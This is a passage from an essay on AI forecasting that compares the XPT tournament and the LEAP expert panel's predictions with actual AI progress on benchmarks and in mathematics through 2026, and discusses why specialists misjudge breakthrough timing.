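The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 people for the XPT. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments who are usually not specialists in the subject. There were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar, reverses these numbers, but a companion article by Hadshar reports that 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

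The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. That is at least 36 hours in total, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey of 2023.

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and revised their forecasts again. In a fourth stage, participants could revise their forecasts once more.

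The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Questions about later years would take too long to resolve, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This method would be a poor test of whether experts predict breakthroughs too late, because a forecaster can score well by sharing everyone else's mistake. The questions scored so far avoid this problem because their outcomes are known.

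Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details of the question by the time they came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject. If the AI experts knew something that the superforecasters didn't, the tournament was an inefficient way to share it.

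### The forecasts about AI

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY, one of the three benchmarks among these measures, tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

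| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal.

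Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters were further off on all four measures, which counts against the claim that specialists underestimate progress in their own field more than outsiders do. This result fits Yudkowsky's remark that a problem looks further from being solved to people further from the leading edge.

The early forecasts for MATH suggest that following the field closely matters. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% during that stage, but the superforecasters had apparently not taken this into account. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. Steinhardt thought the experts might have started higher simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. If so, the experts' advantage was up-to-date news and not necessarily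 better judgement, and an outsider who followed the field closely could have had it too.

Even the experts lacked some relevant information because it was not yet public. One participant later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Most of the other forecasters were therefore estimating how long it would take to make progress that one company had already made but not published.

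At least one participant also cited the 2022 result on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress. But Hadshar lists several reasons teams gave for expecting advanced AI later, including the poor record of past forecasts, such as wrong predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and a belief that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Forecasters who wanted to learn from past errors could therefore have moved their dates earlier or later, depending on which errors they considered.

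### Who the experts were

The comparison is weaker because the experts may not have been typical of AI researchers. They worked on the tournament's subjects at universities, laboratories and think tanks, so some of the AI experts may have studied the risks of AI without building it. Also, only about 30 AI experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI.

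Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised two further problems. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI and expect it soon. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter argued that an expert who agrees to spend months debating human extinction with strangers is probably more open to unusual ideas than most colleagues. Experts like these could easily expect faster progress than the field as a whole.

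The tournament therefore doesn't support the idea that specialists expect breakthroughs later than they come, but it doesn't prove that ordinary AI researchers would have beaten the superforecasters. A fairer test would have asked a random sample of AI conference authors the same questions, paid them as much as the tournament's participants, and kept most of them until the end.

### The forecasts about climate technology

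The answers to the climate questions are evidence that general caution wasn't why the forecasters predicted AI progress too late, though people who spend months thinking about forecasts might learn to distrust any claim of rapid change.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
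| Carbon dioxide that machines removed directly from the air | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Both groups expected far too much carbon capture, and the experts did worse on this question. They forecast 60 times the actual amount, while the superforecasters forecast 32 times.

The specialists expected more progress than the outsiders did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the outsiders' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have shared the climate experts' optimism and been lucky that their field moved quickly.

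People overestimated progress in physical technology, as they had in the older collections of forecasts. Both climate questions were about industrial use rather than first demonstrations, since engineers already knew how to make hydrogen with renewable electricity and remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### How much the resolved questions can prove

Suppose each percentage for AI is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be

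superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

AI experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500.

The four results are closely linked, because a better language model tends to do better at mathematics, exams and reading, so those figures may make both groups look worse calibrated than they were. In the extreme case, where any advance large enough to win the Olympiad medal would also have brought the other three results, the chance of all four would be the same as the chance of the medal alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Events that calibrated experts give an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, so this outcome would be far from proof that the experts were biased.

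The sample also includes the medal partly because AI won it. Forecasters predicted the year of the first gold medal, so the question would still be open if AI had failed in 2025. A similar question, about when an AI system will first pass a set of four demanding tests, remains open. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they would have resolved whatever the scores were. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chance of all three would be 7.2% under the superforecasters' forecasts and 21.4% under the AI experts'. The true figures lie between these and the much smaller ones for independent results. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were too late, but moderate evidence at best that the AI experts' were.

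Forecasts about language models were not always too low. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), another question about QuALITY, was posted on Metaculus and covered the harder part of the benchmark, with marks deducted for wrong answers. The crowd forecast a score of 80.6, but the result was 69.7. Only 36 people took part, and the published result may understate what models could do if nobody had tested the newest ones.

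Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone foresees breakthroughs.

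The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

Combining forecasts works because some people guess too high and others too low. It can't remove an error that they share. If everyone's forecast is off by a common amount b, plus a personal error with standard deviation s, then the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

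√(b² + s² ÷ n).

If forecasters share an error of 10 points and each has a personal error of 20, a single forecaster is typically off by about 22 points. The average of 80 forecasters is still off by about 10, and adding more people hardly helps. The same is roughly true of the median. Most participants underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, so the combined forecast did too.

Later forecasts suggest that such a shared error need not last. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey that asked participants how AI would do on five benchmarks in 2025. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for two, a set of machine-learning research problems and FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The medians were too low for computer security (62% forecast, 82% achieved)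 and simple computer tasks (60%, 72.6%), and too high for repairing software (88%, 80.9%). These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, so they were easier than the tournament's, and the participants had already seen what happened to MATH.

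## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026, and AI's results in mathematics

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, began a longer exercise called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The same people answer five or six questions about once a month, and the panel will run for at least three years. AI has since progressed so quickly, above all in mathematics, that some forecasts for 2027 and even 2030 can already be compared with what happened.

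### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

The organisers tried to avoid the weaknesses of earlier surveys. Experts receive $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy, and typically spend 44 minutes on each survey. Every scored question comes with written rules for deciding the answer. The panel still differs from the people the organisers invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while the share of staff from leading AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues therefore give more weight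 to experts from groups underrepresented on the panel, and found that this barely changed the results. As with ESPAI, weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues split the spread of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between experts

Each part made up about half. The medians below therefore don't show that a large minority expected much faster progress and another expected much slower progress.

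### The forecasts that can be scored

The table combines LEAP's figures with those in Todd's October 2026 review. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 40% |
| The same, by the end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
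| The same, by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026 | Well below 23% in all groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
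| Share of American work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

None of these forecasts was too high, though they are not seven independent tests.

The experts' forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath, where the best score was 19% when the first survey began. The result at the end of 2025 was still within the range that a typical expert thought likely. The September 2026 score was not, because the median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

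The official result could turn out lower. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's developers corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the organisers should have the models tested on the April 2025 version. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, even a perfect system would have scored no more than 58% on that version. Some of the jump from 40% to 94% may therefore come from corrected answer keys.

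Todd gives another reason why forecasters expected too little. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extend the odds instead of the score:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The best score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, so the odds grew from about 0.01 to 0.41, or 30% a month. At the same rate for another 13 months the odds reach

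0.41 × 1.30¹³ ≈ 12,

which is a score of about 92%. The same method gives 57% for the end of 2025, which was too high. It still did better than the median expert on the later date, using figures that anyone could look up.

Other groups forecast the end of 2025 more accurately than LEAP's experts, who were looking only about half a year ahead. The survey that Epoch AI scored was almost exactly right, and 22 people on the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* estimated 42.4%. Many of LEAP's experts were economists and policy researchers who may not have followed the benchmark. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so a survey's result depends partly on who chooses to answer it.

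### Software tasks, revenue and work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, which is a quarter of h if b is 1. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person three hours, not that the AI itself works for three hours.

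LEAP asked its experts about this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. So most of the progress the experts had expected in eight months appeared before the survey closed. In October Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

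The experts also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, that takes

log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings,

or one about every two years. A panelist in the first survey had read METR's results as a four- to tenfold increase every year, which means a doubling every six months or less. The superforecasters gave 2028, so in this case the outsiders expected faster progress than the specialists did. The public said 2037.

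The forecast about work was better than it looks, because the error came from a starting figure that was too low. Panelists saw an estimate from an early draft of an economics paper that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024. A later draft raised the estimate to about 4.1%. A forecaster who said 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore expecting the share to double, but it rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

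Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now. They deserve limited credit for this, since both change slowly and predicting no change would have been as accurate. It is too early to score the forecast by LEAP's experts that the number of white-collar jobs would grow by only 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

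The experts may have been too optimistic about driverless cars. They expected these cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while superforecasters expected 2%. Murphy and colleagues put the national total at about 13.6 million trips a day, so 7% is roughly 950,000. Waymo had more than 3,600 cars in September 2026. If each car makes 24 trips a day, as one panelist assumed, they provide about 86,000 trips a day, or 0.6% of the total. Daily trips would have to grow elevenfold within about a year to reach the experts' forecast.

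### What company leaders predicted

Murphy and colleagues set the panel's forecasts beside what the heads of AI companies had said in public:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Not by that date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
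| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | A result on one of the most famous problems in mathematics within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI announced one after 20 months |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI probably before January 2029 | Open |

One panelist called another of Amodei's predictions, that AI would soon write 90% of code, "a fantastic dud". Todd finds that the leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that someone who expected a result in six to eighteen months when they promised it in six would have done well. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, had a similar record. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, though the largest AI company earned more than forecast.

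Company leaders have an interest in naming early dates, as the promoters of fusion did, but they also know about unpublished work. Over these 18 months, an outsider who ignored them because of that interest would have made less accurate forecasts. This is weak evidence about their AGI predictions, because that question is still open.

### The disputed scenario question

One of LEAP's first questions described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In "slow progress" AI is a capable assistant, in "moderate progress" it is an effective collaborator, and in "rapid progress" it can match or surpass the best people in most fields. There is no objective way to decide which description fits best, so the organisers plan to have the panel vote in December 2030. They asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

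The average answer for "rapid progress" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario, which is a different claim. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of colleagues will vote for "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance that everyone will vote for it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first is certain that the scenario will lose the vote.

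The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting the sentence.

The correction does not resolve a second objection. Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An optimistic Wall Street analyst thought general-purpose household robots were about a decade away. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no way to say so, and the wording may have led others to treat it as the least that could happen. The answers are therefore poor evidence of how likely the experts thought stagnation or very rapid progress was.

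### How long researchers thought open problems would last

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another, but they did not all forecast the same event:

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers in ESPAI, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |
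| 17 people on Metaculus, as of June 2026 | An AI "operating independently" settles a Millennium Prize problem, and a journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |
| 277 experts in LEAP, August and September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The ESPAI entry follows Todd's paraphrase of the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers had forecast that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem in about 2050, so they do not seem to have predicted an earlier date the following year.

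LEAP asked whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answer is yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who say that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The survey dates and the number of experts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter because it allows no human help.

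If LEAP's probabilities rise steadily between 2030 and 2040, they reach 50% around 2038, about sixteen years before the ESPAI date. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because LEAP counts AI assistance. AI systems also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, between the two surveys.

Many sceptical panelists pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. It took more than seven years to award the only one it has given. They thought this made a yes by 2027 almost impossible, however good the mathematics. The 10% forecast for 2027 therefore partly reflects how long the institute takes to award a prize, which matters much less for the 2040 forecast.

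### The results of 2026

In June 2026, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems on ten problems in a test called First Proof. Four systems between them earned passing grades on seven, Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had made significant research contributions on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

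In August OpenAI published new results on ten open mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding them would have cost about $2,000 at its ordinary prices for an existing model. According to a comment at Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried the Millennium problems, without success.

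That changed the following month, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd wrote in late October that formal validation could take several years.

On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give figures for the 372 problems they cover:

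| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372, or 9% |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete computer-checked proof | 42% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those OpenAI tried. It failed at most of them, but each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so OpenAI could afford a low success rate. A mathematician can spend years on a single problem and so has to choose it much more carefully.

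One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of ½. If true, it would determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians already knew that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had never proved that they all stay below some fixed number less than 1. The model proved that none exceeds ⅞, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the manuscripts.

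Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the early work, so the proof may not meet Metaculus's condition that the AI work independently. It has a good chance of meeting LEAP's condition, since Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

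The ESPAI date was about 28 years too late, a slightly larger error than the one for the Putnam competition. LEAP's median is harder to fault, because experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 to something that happened in 2026, and one such surprise is compatible with good calibration. However, the same panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and it made the two forecasts within a few months of each other.

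### Counting solved problems

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) called an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Counting solved problems on a fixed list avoids the selection effect of looking only at famous results, but these counts can also mislead. A website that tracks the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

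In a count published on 2 December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, in a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in two collections, although some observers had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them, since a computer can search for a single example that disproves a general statement. They made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

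The count is good evidence that progress sped up enormously, but it covers only problems that mathematicians discuss often, and AI companies are most likely to try those. The rate for obscure problems could be quite different.

### How mathematicians reacted

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, collected short responses in the days after OpenAI's release. Tim Santens had thought of the ⅞ result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after finding that the model had used one of his favourite techniques on two problems with almost nothing in common.

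The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange new identities. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

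Mathematicians were also using AI in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. In September, before the largest results, Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that nobody could predict where mathematicians would be in two years, or even in three months.

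### Which ingredients existed in December 2024

When the ESPAI researchers gave their date of 2054, the main methods were already public:

| Ingredient | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Language models trained on mathematical text | Minerva had reached 50.3% on MATH in 2022 |
| Training on problems whose answers a computer can check | OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make its model o1 reason better, and released a first version in September |
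| More computing time for each answer | o1 did better when it reasoned for longer |
| Proof checking by computer | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean and helped to reach silver-medal standard at that summer's Olympiad |
| Software that lets a model work through many steps as an agent | Early versions existed but were unreliable |
| A model that can solve important open problems | Missing |

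In March 2025 Todd argued that the four main drivers of progress (training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software for agents) would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. But he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

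LEAP's panelists had not overlooked the existing ingredients, so this case is weaker support than it seems for the claim that experts do. In their written reasons, the optimists named Lean, AlphaProof, reinforcement learning and the fact that a computer can check a proof. They also knew that 20 people at Google DeepMind had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for three years. The sceptics knew about current language models too, but thought that solving such problems would take "entirely new architectures" or "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but apparently lacked deep creativity.

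Their mistake was closer to Newcomb's, since they asked for a new kind of AI as he had asked for a new metal or force. The comparison holds only if the models of 2026 were improved versions of the earlier ones, which outsiders can't fully check. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results and had published its prompts for only ten of those results.

Sauer's experience suggests that mathematicians had overlooked ideas in their own literature. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. It had already appeared in a paper by Sauer and Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert later extended, and the model drew on both works. As with Swanson's articles on fish oil, part of the solution had been published where the people working on the problem were not looking. A system trained on most of the literature in every field has an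 advantage in making such connections. It is unclear how many of the 372 results came about this way.

Some people did expect fast progress. The top tenth of LEAP's experts, about 28 people, gave at least a 44% chance of a Millennium result by the end of 2027. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the wave of results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025. Hassabis was right that a result was near, but he expected it a few months too soon and from his own company.

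Schmidt's successful forecast is weak evidence of skill, because with enough public forecasts somebody will be right. Hassabis had better grounds, since his company was working on one of the problems and he could see progress that most of LEAP's panelists could not. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that a puzzle looks more complete at the leading edge. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians inside several laboratories, including those whose projects failed, had written down their probabilities in 2024.

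## Why specialists might misjudge the distance in their own field

Being close to the work probably helped Hassabis, but it didn't help Niels Bohr, who thought in 1936 that nuclear energy was getting more remote, or the builders of ZETA, who thought in 1958 that they had achieved fusion. Most of the proposed explanations for why specialists expect breakthroughs too late come from Yudkowsky, while psychologists have a well-tested explanation for why they expect them too soon.

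### Not knowing how to do it

Yudkowsky's main argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, which takes 20 rolls on average. However many rolls have failed, the player should still expect to need 20 more. Just before the 1 appears, her estimate is 19 rolls too high, even though she reasoned correctly.

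A technology could behave in the same way, as some of the unsolved survey tasks may have done. If it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a well-calibrated forecaster always gives a median of about 14 years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), so every forecast she makes in the last five years before it arrives will be at least nine years too late. When Yudkowsky says that technologies still seem decades away five years before they appear, he is looking only at forecasts made shortly before the arrival, which would tend to be late even if nobody were biased.

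Unlike the die player, researchers learn as they go. Bohr in 1936 was in much the same position as the player, since nobody had discovered fission and he couldn't know how soon anyone would. By early 1939, physicists knew what to measure next. Yudkowsky accepts that by the time Fermi was three months from finishing the pile, he no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away. Wilbur Wright is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests, because within weeks of his "fifty years" forecast he told an audience of engineers which problem was left. The argument is strongest when nobody knows what is missing, and in that case it implies that forecasts carry little information, not that they are too late on average.

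### Daily failures

Specialists also spend their days on things that don't work. Yudkowsky notes that when the heads of AI laboratories explain why AGI is far off, they often describe how hard it is to get current systems to do anything impressive. He thinks this difficulty is weak evidence about timing, because laboratories give their best engineers hard problems, so the work will feel difficult however close AGI is.

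Tools also improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years must pass before one computer science graduate can reproduce a neural network result in a week. The most common answer was five. Computer Go fits this fairly well. In 2008 Sutskever and Nair could not get a small network to play at a reasonable level, and six years later a larger one matched a strong search program. Go specialists who remembered the failures were relying on out-of-date experience of what the tools could do.

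Yudkowsky compares the laboratory heads to Rutherford, who in 1933 still had to split atoms by bombarding them. Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was dismissing energy from fission, but nobody had discovered fission yet, and Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew.

Failures are often good evidence, and forecasters who don't see them can be too optimistic. Hinton understood neural networks but not radiologists' daily work, and the dates he predicted were too early. If seeing problems generally made specialists too pessimistic, outsiders should predict faster progress than specialists do. But in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than the AI experts did.

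### Ingredients in other fields

A specialist may not know about a useful technique or finding because it comes from another field. Yudkowsky writes that people rarely allow for techniques of which they have "no inkling". The cases support this explanation better than the others. The neural networks that transformed computer Go came from image recognition. Chemists identified the barium from which physicists concluded that uranium had split. Doctors who treated Raynaud's didn't read about fish oil. Roman Sauer was stunned when an AI applied one of his favourite techniques to two unrelated problems.

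But specialists can also expect too much from other fields. The Wrights hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, who turned out not to have one. Early AI researchers thought psychologists would explain human thinking within a few years. Forecasters who know little about another field may predict a breakthrough too late because they overlook something useful there, or too early because they count on something that doesn't exist.

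### Fear of looking foolish

Yudkowsky's fire alarm analogy comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking panicky than about wasting effort, and that AI researchers avoid saying AGI might be near for a similar reason.

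He adds that while most of the researchers on the conference panel agreed that AGI was very far off, two famous ones stayed quiet. Hassabis was in the room when he asked what would be impossible within two years, and everyone knew that if they named something too easy, Hassabis could have DeepMind do it. A wrong answer would soon have embarrassed them, but nobody could check "very far off" for decades.

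He also blames social pressure for the gap in the 2016 survey between the forecasts of 44 years for all tasks and 121 years for all occupations. A commenter offered a more mundane explanation, and another who knew the survey confirmed the details. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when machines would take over four particular jobs, and then one that they expected to be automated especially late. To be consistent, they had to put "all occupations" later still. This explains at least some of the gap without assuming that respondents were afraid of looking foolish.

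If experts gave late forecasts to protect their reputations, they should be more hopeful in private than in public. Chanute fits this pattern, since he told engineers there was "some hope" of flight but privately urged the Wrights to continue. Fermi also sounded more dismissive when he said "Nuts!" than when Rabi pressed him and he put the chance at 10%. But Rutherford was equally scornful in private, and Wilbur Wright was gloomier with his brother than with the engineers. Bold forecasts also don't always do much harm to a forecaster's reputation. Musk missed his 2017 date for a self-driving trip across America and two years later promised a million robotaxis.

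### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is one of the best-documented causes of forecasts that are too early. People believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between working out the steps of the task at hand and looking at how long similar tasks took. People who only work out the steps tend to leave out delays, because a plan rarely includes the things that go wrong.

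*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this on 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student gave a best estimate of the time remaining, and estimates that assumed everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could.

| Estimate | Average | Students who finished within it |
|---|---|---|
| If everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
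| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 days | – |

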